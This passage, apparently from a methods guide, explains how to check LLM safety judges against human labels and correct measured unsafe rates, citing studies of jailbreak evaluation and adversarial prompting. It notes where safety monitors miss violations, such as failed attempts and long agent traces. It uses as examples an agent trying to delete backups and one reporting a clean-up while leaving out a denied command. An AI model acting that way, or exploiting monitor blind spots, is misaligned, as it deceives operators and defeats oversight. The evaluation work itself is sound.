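A random sample of the test traces is the easiest to interpret because every figure calculated from it applies directly to the test. However, when unsafe traces are rare, a random sample contains too few of them. At a base rate of 1.3%, a sample of 250 traces would include only three or four unsafe ones.

Evaluators can instead enrich the sample by adding traces that are likely to be unsafe, for example from past incidents or deliberate provocation. The 250-trace set, with its 50 unsafe cases, looks like a sample of this kind. Sensitivity and specificity from an enriched set still apply to the test because each is calculated within one class, but only if the added traces are about as hard to judge as those in the test. Fifty blatant violations would overstate the judge's ability to catch subtle ones. Kappa, raw agreement and the share of flags that are correct change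 with the proportion of unsafe traces, as the two columns above show, so a report should not quote them from an enriched set as if they described the test.

A third option is to choose traces by the judge's verdict. Many evaluators do this informally when they read the flagged traces to see whether the judge was right. Suppose humans label all 60 flagged traces and find that 11 are unsafe. The evaluator now knows that 18% of the flags are correct, but not how many of the 940 traces the judge passed are unsafe. With the same 60 labels, the judge's sensitivity would be 79% (11 of 14) if 3 of the passed traces are unsafe, or 10% (11 of 105) if 94 are.

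The evaluator therefore has to label some of the passed traces too. Suppose the raters label a random quarter of them, 235 of 940, and find one unsafe.

| Judge's verdict | Traces | Labelled | Found unsafe | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Passed | 940 | 235 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Flagged traces are heavily over-represented among the labels. Each labelled trace from the passed group stands for four, so it should count four times when calculating sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is then 11 of 15, or 73%, and specificity is 936 of 985, or 95%. Without the weighting, they would wrongly come out as 92% (11 of 12) and 83% (234 of 283).

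Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. One miss in a sample of 235 is compatible with anything from 1 to about 19 misses among the 940, which puts sensitivity between 37% and 92%. An evaluator can narrow this range by labelling more of the passed traces that look suspicious, such as those a keyword search or a second judge picked out. The weights work only if every trace had some chance of selection and the evaluator knows what that chance was.

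### Two large comparisons

The gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement is especially clear in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). Six models judged 356 pairs of queries and responses. Of these, 300 concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned more obvious harms such as violence and crime. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses. The judges answered yes or no on six criteria, in English and five other languages. The table gives the agreement among the six judges in English.

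| Criterion | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Regulated advice: alpha | Overt harm: raw agreement | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Safety | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Warnings | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

On helpfulness, raw agreement is 90% for both kinds of query, but alpha is 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for the other kind. The judges called nearly all the advice helpful, so they would have agreed on most of it by chance. Alpha could not be calculated for the safety labels that GPT-4o-mini, also a judge, gave to advice responses. It gave every response the same label in all six languages, so its raw agreement with itself was 100%. When only one label is used, expected disagreement is zero and the formula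 divides by zero.

The six judges need not have answered at random to produce the alpha of −0.04 for the safety of regulated advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of these responses unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice. If one judge called everything unsafe and the other five called everything safe, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would agree, for a raw agreement of 67%, but alpha would be about −0.2. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the rubric, which did not specify whether giving regulated advice counts as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not check whether Haiku or the other judges were right.

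*Judge's Verdict* compares model judges with people on an easier kind of task. Han and colleagues gave 54 models and three trained annotators the same 1,994 answers to score as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Of the 54 models, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a second test, which compared each model's kappa with the humans' own. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.82 but failed the second test with a kappa of 0.73.

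The nine judges that passed only the first test are further evidence that a report should not rely on correlation. But the pass rate is weak evidence about safety judges, because safety cases rarely have a reference answer.

### When the human raters disagree

If two raters disagree about the server agent, what the evaluator should do depends on the reason.

The rubric may be ambiguous. If it does not cover failed attempts, one rater may judge the trace by the attempt on the backups and the other by the lack of damage. The evaluator can add a sentence about failed attempts to the rubric and have both raters relabel the trace and any others the sentence affects.

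One of the raters may lack the expertise to realise that the command would have deleted the backups. The evaluator then needs a better-qualified rater, because a vote among three unqualified ones would only hide the problem. Unqualified raters may also make the judge's agreement figure too high. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets and found that, on tasks with graded scores, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. The models are old now, but the result is a reason to check the raters' qualifications before accepting a high agreement figure.

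Raters may also understand both the trace and the rubric and still disagree because their values differ. If an agent reports a completed clean-up without mentioning a denied command, one rater may think it deceived its operator, while another may see a harmless omission. The evaluator could write a rule for this too, but that would mean choosing one rater's values over the other's, and the evaluator should disclose that choice in the report.

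Qualified raters can disagree substantially. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the study's author and one clinician agreed on 47 of 50 answers, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa between that clinician and a second, independent one was only 0.47. The paper attributes part of the low figure to the dominance of one label, but Gwet's AC1 for the same pair is just 0.50, so most of the disagreement seems to be real. All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, so the size of their apparent error depends on which clinician supplies the reference labels.

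Forcing raters to choose between two labels can hide their uncertainty. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a rater who finds both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable still has to pick one, and that people and model judges may lean in opposite directions when they do. They propose letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. In the final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new method.

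An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no unsafe rate can still use a majority label, but should keep each rater's label and report the judge's errors separately for traces on which the raters disagreed. Suppose the raters disagreed on 30 of the 250 traces, and 12 of the judge's 20 errors were on those 30. The judge would then be wrong on 40% of the contested traces but on fewer than 4% of the unanimous ones. If all 20 errors were on unanimous traces, the judge would have the same sensitivity and specificity, but its errors would be more serious.

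### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A judge can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other, although agreement between raters is commonly treated as the upper limit. Suppose three raters each label 90% of traces correctly and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A judge that was always right would agree with each rater 90% of the time, and with their majority vote about 97% of the time.

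Model judges sometimes agree with human raters more closely than other humans do. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), which scores the reasoning of AI models for safety, the average kappa on the "unsafe" label was 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between a judge and a human. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a human "upper bound" for some of their datasets from the agreement between single raters and the combined ratings. On a set of recipes, the bound was 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.78.

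In *Judge's Verdict*, five of the 54 judges had a higher average kappa with the annotators (at most 0.813) than the annotators had with each other (0.801). Han and colleagues class four judges as "super-consistent" because they score more than one standard deviation above the human average. That standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and no judge would qualify if the cut-off were 1.5 standard deviations. Han and colleagues also leave open whether such judges are more accurate than people or miss subtleties that people disagree about.

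The alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror's *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the judge with human raters more directly. It sets aside one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. The judge passes if it does about as well as the excluded rater, or better, for at least half of the raters. The test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items, and all the raters should label the same items.

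*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that last requirement. Its procedure draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this many times on resampled items. The judge passes if the evaluator can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. If the humans' alpha is 0.80, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.78, and if the humans' alpha is 0.20, it must stay above 0.12.

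With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed, and in 49 of those the judge's label raised the panel's agreement. One set of images came with an independent answer key, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the more accurate judges were the ones that passed. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. On other datasets the judges fell far short of people. In one, about loneliness, the humans' alpha was 0.90, but the panel's alpha was never above 0.61 when a judge's label was included.

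A pass is weaker evidence when the human raters barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the humans' alpha is below 0.2, and found in simulations that a judge giving random labels can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1. They also found that about 100 items are often enough, but at a base rate of 1.3%, a random 100 traces would contain only one or two unsafe ones, so a pass would mostly show that the judge can recognise safe behaviour.

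A model judge can pass a test against a whole pool of raters but fail within some groups. Omar and colleagues found this on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings from people of varied backgrounds. The humans' alpha was only 0.20, which may partly explain why Bavaresco and colleagues had found kappas around or below zero for older models on the same conversations. With their best prompts, four of the 11 newer judges passed against the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters. An evaluator whose raters come from one country or profession could not detect a gap like this.

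Human labels do, however, limit what an evaluator can prove. In the example with three raters, a perfect judge would appear wrong on the 3% of traces where the majority was mistaken, while a judge that copied the majority's mistakes would appear flawless. If the raters and the judge all overlook the same command in a long log, every agreement statistic improves. The evaluator can check for such shared mistakes by planting violations in some traces, because the correct label for those traces is known before anyone reads them.

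## Checking the judge on the kind of output it will score

Suppose the 250 labelled traces come from an earlier version of the agent, which did short tasks in English, and the 1,000 test traces come from its successor, which does longer tasks in several languages. The judge's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% describe its performance on the older traces. They apply to the new traces only if the judge classifies them about as accurately, which cannot be determined from the old labels.

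### What can differ

A change of tested model is easy to overlook because the tasks, rubric and judge stay the same. But models differ in how they refuse, hedge and lay out an answer, and *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that minor changes with no bearing on safety can raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test that spreads harmful requests over several turns, people checked a GPT-4.1-mini judge on replies from five models. Agreement was especially low for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, which an evaluator would have missed by checking the judge only on the other three models.

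The language of the responses can matter as much. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 both graded Llama 3 8B's responses to harmful prompts in ten languages. In English, they labelled 9 and 8 responses unsafe and none invalid. In Swahili, they labelled 129 and 133 unsafe, but GPT-4o labelled 94 invalid and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 71. The two unsafe rates are 41% and 42% if the invalid responses are included in the total, and 59% and 55% if they are excluded. Because neither judge labelled any English responses invalid, a check in English alone would have missed this disagreement. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) follows a better practice. It compares its Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge with human labels on 75 English responses, 55 Chinese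 responses and 55 that mix the two languages, and reports a kappa of 0.86 on unsafe compliance.

Agreement also varies by harm category. The six judges in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study agreed far more closely about overt harm than about regulated advice.

Judges make errors on agent traces that a check on chat replies would miss. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tests agents that use risky third-party add-ons. Claude Haiku 4.5, as a judge, often treated failed calls as benign, although its prompt required it to count forbidden attempts as dangerous. It might well pass the server agent, which tried and failed to delete the backups. A calibration set in which every violation succeeded would not reveal this weakness. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, often did not open the files that held the evidence, and its agreement with the paper's main judge rose substantially when it did. Longer traces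 give a judge more to skip, so a calibration set of short traces may overstate its reliability.

### An audit under adversarial prompting

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined several of these differences together. It put 100 harmful requests, chosen at random from the public test set HarmBench, to four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B. It used five prompting conditions. The first used the plain request, sampled repeatedly. The second had another model rewrite the request, and the third tried up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of it. The last two used an automated search for text to append to the request, and a judge's scores guided one of these searches.

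A judge called StrongREJECT then scored the outputs, and people labelled only those that it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves, and annotators on the Labelbox platform, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled 4,272. The scale ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. Of the 6,642 outputs, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct. (The paper gives 78% as the harmful share, apparently because it transposed the two percentages.)

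For the main test, the researchers selected 2,746 of these outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and condition, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time. They tested four specialised judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and a classifier released with HarmBench.

| Judge and outputs | Result |
|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B | 45% accuracy |
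| HarmBench classifier, plain requests to Gemma 3 27B | 58% accuracy |
| JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, judge-guided search | AUROC 0.48 |
| JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, search without a judge | AUROC 0.64 |
| Average over the judges, all 100 requests | 57% accuracy (53% in a figure caption) |
| Average over the judges, 41 easiest requests | 70% accuracy |

AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a random harmful output a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. JailJudge's AUROC values were low, so a different cut-off would not have fixed its poor performance. Outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge than those from larger ones, and accuracy also varied across conditions and six categories of harm, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. The gain on the 41 easiest requests is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked those requests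 by the judges' accuracy on the same labels.

The paper then corrects the success rates by multiplying each by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In its leading example, the condition with many altered copies has the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. An evaluator relying on the raw figures would have named the wrong condition as the most dangerous.

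This correction is rough. It can only lower a rate, because it ignores harmful outputs that the judge did not flag. It can also lower a rate too far when a request has several flagged outputs. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, five flagged outputs for one request will include at least one harmful output 71% of the time. The paper therefore advises evaluators to collect several flagged outputs per request rather than stop at the first.

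### What "near chance" means

The researchers conclude that judges perform on average only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial tests. This holds for the outputs they labelled, but they chose those outputs in a way that made the test unusually hard.

The running example's judge flagged 40 unsafe traces and 10 safe ones. Suppose a test set contains only flagged traces, balanced at 10 unsafe and 10 safe. An exact copy of the judge would flag all 20 and be right on 10, an accuracy of 50%, although it was right on 92% of the full 250. Any judge that makes much the same mistakes as the one that did the filtering will score close to chance. The judges in the audit did share mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

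The audit therefore shows that these judges were poor at separating StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false alarms, a task for which an evaluator might use a second judge. It does not measure their accuracy on all the outputs of an adversarial test, most of which are refusals or irrelevant text. It also cannot measure their overall miss rates, because it has no labels for the outputs StrongREJECT did not flag.

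The labels also reflect one definition of harm. Annotators assessed whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. A judge that used a stricter definition and rated useless instructions as safe would agree less with the labels.

The same HarmBench classifier did much better on other data. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested it on 400 human-labelled responses that included refusals, and it was right on 88.3%. Mu also tested a judge prompt from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, on 330 responses with the refusals removed. Its accuracy was 85.5%, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct.

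### Newer general-purpose judges

None of the audit's four judges was a current general-purpose model given a rubric. Recent results for such models are better, though uneven. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 200 responses, of which GPT-4o-mini had flagged half and passed half. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the humans on 93%, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, the specialised Llama-Guard-2 on 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%. All four did far better than chance, but the newest model came last, so an evaluator cannot assume that a newer judge needs less checking.

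The 93% figure also doesn't show that nearly all of the judge's errors were misses. GPT-4o-mini flagged 100 responses as unsafe, with one false alarm, and missed 13 of the 112 that humans found unsafe. Misses at that rate would accumulate quickly in a test where the judge passes most outputs.

GPT-4o-mini did far worse in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which tested judges on 200 responses sorted by how confident another judge had been. Ten of the 200 were harmful, but the other judge had confidently passed them. GPT-4o-mini caught none of these ten, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught only the same one. Where the other judge had been uncertain, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful responses. It also flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 58.1%.

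The frontier models were clearly better on uncertain cases but barely better on confident misses. Ten cases is a small sample, and some may be debatable, since the two human annotators disagreed on 29 of the 200 responses. Even so, neither GPT-4o-mini's 93% nor its zero out of ten can be taken as its accuracy on every kind of output. Dev and colleagues similarly found that none of the four judges they tested was reliable on all four benchmarks.

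### Many attempts at one task

Some evaluations allow many attempts at each task and count the task as unsafe if the judge flags any of them. Others keep only the attempt with the highest score. Either rule can turn a low rate of false alarms into a high one. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless attempts, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *K* harmless attempts is:

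1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*

| Harmless attempts | False alarms on 1% of attempts | False alarms on 5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The judge in the running example has a specificity of 95%, so the right-hand column applies to it. If a perfectly behaved agent attempted 50 tasks 20 times each, the judge would flag about 50 of the 1,000 traces, for a raw unsafe rate of 5%. But about 32 of the 50 tasks would have at least one flagged trace, and would count as unsafe if one flag is enough.

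Real errors tend to cluster, because a judge that misreads one reply to a request is likely to misread similar replies. Clustering lowers the share of tasks with at least one false alarm. If the judge raised false alarms on 10% of attempts in half the tasks and none in the rest, that share would be about 44%. If it raised them on every attempt in 5% of tasks and none in the rest, the share would be 5%. An evaluator therefore needs to measure false alarms per task as well as per attempt.

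*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows how a judge's false successes build up over repeated attempts and cluster on particular prompts. It generated 12 million completions from a small Qwen model, using 400 prompts. On the 20 prompts that were hardest to break, almost all the successes one judge reported were false. These false successes made up about 1.4% of completions, and the rate varied by prompt. At 1.4%, about 50 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one false success.

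Repeated attempts also find real failures. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that an attack with a 1% chance of really succeeding on each attempt will succeed at least once in 90 attempts about 60% of the time. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 100 times each. A keyword search counted all 50 requests as successes, and a Qwen3 judge counted half. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of the successes counted by the judge were real.

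Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that selects among attempts. Human raters should label the attempts that the procedure selects, because a sample of all attempts would contain few of the judge's most misleading errors. Reports should also give the number of attempts per task, because it can change which method scores higher. In one of their experiments, one method led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

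An easier precaution is to require two flags per task. In the example with 20 attempts, this cuts the false-alarm rate from 64% to 26%, but it may discard real failures that occurred only once. It also does little for tasks that the judge repeatedly gets wrong. Having people read the selected trace for each of the 32 flagged tasks would address both problems.

### Labelling and reporting by stratum

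A stratum is a group of traces that share a feature likely to affect the judge. The evaluator should first list the groups found in the traces to be scored, by tested model, prompting condition, harm category, language and length. Crossing all five features would produce too many groups, so it is better to pick the two or three most likely to cause scoring errors. Skimming some traces or comparing two judges can help with the choice.

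Raters then label safe and unsafe cases in every stratum. Suppose the 250 calibration traces divide by length as follows.

| | Short traces | Long traces | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe traces flagged | 28 of 30 | 12 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 60% | 80% |
| Safe traces passed | 116 of 120 | 74 of 80 | 190 of 200 |
| Specificity | 97% | 92.5% | 95% |

The judge's average catch rate of 80% doesn't match its rate on either short or long traces. If four fifths of the unsafe traces in the real test are long, the judge will catch about 67% of them overall. The report should give the 60% rate for long traces beside the 80% average, along with the proportions of short and long traces in the test.

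Sensitivity and specificity are better than kappa for comparing strata, because kappa also changes with the share of unsafe cases. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), GPT-5-Nano applied the same rubric to two large human-labelled datasets. Kappa was lower on the second (0.77 against 0.84), although raw agreement was higher (93.0% against 91.9%).

Results for each label are also useful because they show where a judge is weak. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of how models handle cultural norms, reports an overall kappa of 0.72 for its GPT-5.5 judge, with 0.80 for "harmful" responses and only 0.62 for "evasive" ones.

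The worst stratum can look bad by chance. Suppose the judge's true sensitivity is 80% everywhere and the 50 unsafe traces are split evenly, with ten in each of five strata. The judge still has a 47% chance of catching six or fewer of the ten in at least one stratum. A report should therefore give the worst figure with its counts and interval. For the long traces above, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%, which is wide but excludes the 80% average.

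Sometimes there is too little evidence to publish results for each stratum. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pools the results for each hazard across all eight tested systems rather than giving them for each system, partly because its evaluator's error rate is above target and any margin of error would reflect only sampling variation. Withholding figures is reasonable in such cases, as long as the report explains why and still gives the judge's error rates.

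The evaluator needs fresh labels when the tested model, language, type of task or attempt limit changes, since error rates measured on one model may not carry over to another. Labelling 200 randomly chosen traces from the new agent would be enough for a fair check of specificity. Sensitivity takes more effort to check because it requires many unsafe traces, which are rare. Even if the judge caught 30 out of 30, its miss rate could still be nearly 10%. When the new agent produces too few unsafe traces to check, the report should state that the 80% sensitivity comes from a different model and is an assumption for this one.

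## Correcting the unsafe rate for the judge's errors

If the judge's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% hold for the 1,000 test traces, a short formula turns its flagged rate of 6% into an estimate of the true unsafe rate.

### From 6% to 1.3%

Call the true unsafe rate θ and the flagged rate *p*. Flags come from the unsafe traces that the judge catches and the safe traces that it wrongly flags, so on average:

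p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

For this judge, p = 0.05 + 0.75θ. The 0.05 is the false-alarm rate, and each percentage point of unsafe behaviour adds only 0.75 points to the flagged rate. Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the example's figures, that is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.75, or about 1.3%.

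This is called the Rogan-Gladen estimate, after the statisticians who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. They show that, with "positive" meaning "unsafe", the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. For this judge the threshold is 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%, the base rate at which its errors cancelled in the calibration set. The true rate for a model close to release will usually be far below that, so the raw rate will be too high, but it will be too low in an adversarial test where most attacks succeed.

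Overstating the danger hides progress, even if it may seem cautious. If a developer halved a model's true unsafe rate from 4% to 2%, this judge's flagged rate would fall only from 8% to 6.5%.

### The interval around the corrected rate

The correction uses error rates that the evaluator estimated from 250 traces, so its interval must account for chance variation in those traces as well as in the 1,000. Lee and colleagues take their method for calculating the interval from work on animal disease by Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel. The method first adds a few imaginary cases to each count, which makes the interval more accurate in small samples.

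| Quantity | Observed | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 60 of 1,000 (6.00%) | 61.92 of 1,003.84 (6.17%) |
| Specificity | 190 of 200 (95.00%) | 191 of 202 (94.55%) |
| Sensitivity | 40 of 50 (80.00%) | 41 of 52 (78.85%) |

Each calibration group gains one correct and one incorrect verdict. The test set gains 3.84 traces, half of them flagged, because 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the multiplier for a 95% interval. The calculation then runs as follows, using the adjusted figures:

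1. The corrected rate is (0.0617 + 0.9455 − 1) / (0.7885 + 0.9455 − 1) = 0.98%.
2. The test traces contribute p(1 − p) / 1,003.84 = 0.0000577 to the variance, the square of the typical chance error.
3. The safe calibration traces contribute (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / 202 = 0.0002499.
4. The unsafe calibration traces contribute θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / 52 = 0.0000003.
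5. The square root of the sum is 0.01755. Dividing by 0.734, the denominator in step 1, gives a standard error of 2.39 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.69 points.
6. A further small-sample adjustment moves the centre down by 0.17 points, to 0.82%.

The interval runs from −3.9% to 5.5%. A rate cannot be negative, so the evaluator reports 0 to 5.5%. The earlier interval for the flagged rate, 4.7% to 7.6%, doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

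Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, using a judge that catches 70% of bad answers and passes 90% of good ones, with 1,000 test cases and 200 human labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the method's intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

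They then estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and set aside 10% of the votes for calibration in each of 100 random splits. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide may be tolerable for a win rate near 50%, but they would be useless for an unsafe rate of 1% or 2%.

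### Which extra labels help

The safe calibration traces account for 81% of the variance in the example and the unsafe ones for 0.1%. Nearly all the test traces are safe, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects almost every trace. The corrected rate would be 2.6% if the judge's specificity were 96% and zero if it were 94%. Changing the sensitivity to 70% or 90% would move the corrected rate only to 1.5% or 1.2%.

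Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the same imbalance for a related method. An error in sensitivity has θ / (1 − θ) times the effect of an equal error in the false-alarm rate, where θ is the true unsafe rate. When θ is 1.3%, a one-point error in the false-alarm rate matters about 74 times as much as a one-point error in sensitivity.

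The next table shows what more data would buy, assuming the judge keeps the same error rates and flags the same share of traces.

| Evidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 200 safe labels, 50 unsafe labels, 1,000 test traces | 0 to 5.5% |
| The same, with 1,000 unsafe labels | 0 to 5.4% |
| The same, with 10,000 test traces | 0 to 4.9% |
| The same, with 1,000 safe labels | 0 to 4.2% |
| The same, with 1,000 safe labels and 10,000 test traces | 0 to 3.2% |

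Safe traces are also much easier to find than unsafe ones.

For a fixed number of labels, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten safe and ten unsafe cases, then using its error rates to set the ratio of safe to unsafe labels at (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)), where p is the flagged rate. Here the ratio is about 7.8, so 250 labels would divide into roughly 222 safe and 28 unsafe. The existing split of 200 and 50 is close to this, so the evaluator would gain more from adding labels than from changing the split. An evaluator who also wants to know what the judge misses should keep the 50 unsafe traces, since the rule is designed only to narrow the interval for the overall rate.

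Better statistics can help a little. Shen and colleagues estimate the unsafe rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within plausible ranges derived from the human labels. On unsafe replies from Alpaca-7B, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, this cut the mean squared error by about 9% compared with leading alternatives. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence cut it by more than 30% when labels were scarce, though even that would make the typical error only about a sixth smaller. The method reduces the overall error but introduces a small bias.

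*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy, where violations are rare. The company normally reports the uncorrected rate, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the judge's false-alarm rate is 5% and the measured rate is 6%, which is far above that threshold. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.6% for the correction to be optional.

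### Testing against a limit

A release decision may depend on whether the unsafe rate is below 5%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test this with a cut-off for the flagged rate. They first calculate the share of traces the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the 5% limit, which here is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 8.75%. They then subtract a margin for chance in both the test traces and the calibration set. Here, a margin of 2.9 points keeps the risk of passing a model at the limit to about 5% and gives a cut-off of 5.9%. The model narrowly fails because its flagged rate is 6.0%.

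If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin would shrink to 1.5 points, the cut-off would rise to 7.3% and the same model would pass comfortably. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "Oracle Gap", and found it in every practical method they compared. A safe model can therefore fail because there are too few human labels, but treating the estimated error rates as exact can let an unsafe model pass.

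### Prediction-powered inference

A second method starts from the average difference between the judge and the raters on the same traces. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few careful measurements. For an unsafe rate, the estimate is:

θ = flagged rate in the test set − (flagged rate − human unsafe rate, both in the labelled set)

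The term in brackets, called the rectifier, is the judge's average error. The method needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but its basic version needs the labelled traces to be a random sample of the same kind of traces as the test set.

Suppose the evaluator draws 250 new traces at random from the same source as the test traces. Raters find 3 unsafe, a rate of 1.2%. The judge flags 2 of those 3 and 13 of the 247 safe traces, a rate of 6%. The rectifier is the difference, 4.8 points, and the estimate is 6% − 4.8% = 1.2%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the same figure from the same data, but with a larger standard error.

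| Method, using the 250 random labels | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.2% | 2.65 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.2% | 1.65 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.2% | 0.69 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 1.2% | 0.67 points |

These standard errors are rough because there are only 3 unsafe traces, but the differences are large. Ignoring the judge works much better than either of the first two methods. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that their basic method helps only if the gap between prediction and truth varies less than the truth itself. This judge raises 13 false alarms in a set with 3 unsafe traces, so its verdicts add more noise than they remove.

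PPI++ deals with the problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

θ = human unsafe rate + λ × (flagged rate in the test set − flagged rate in the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The weight that minimises the variance here is about 0.10. At that weight, a thousand verdicts from the judge reduce the standard error by just 3%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the table's ranking of the corrections holds generally. For large random samples and an imperfect but informative judge, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen, and PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as either. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, using 10% of the votes as labels. The average 90% interval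 was 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for basic prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. Their simulations used true rates of 10% to 90%, so they don't show how well the intervals perform when failures are as rare as in the example.

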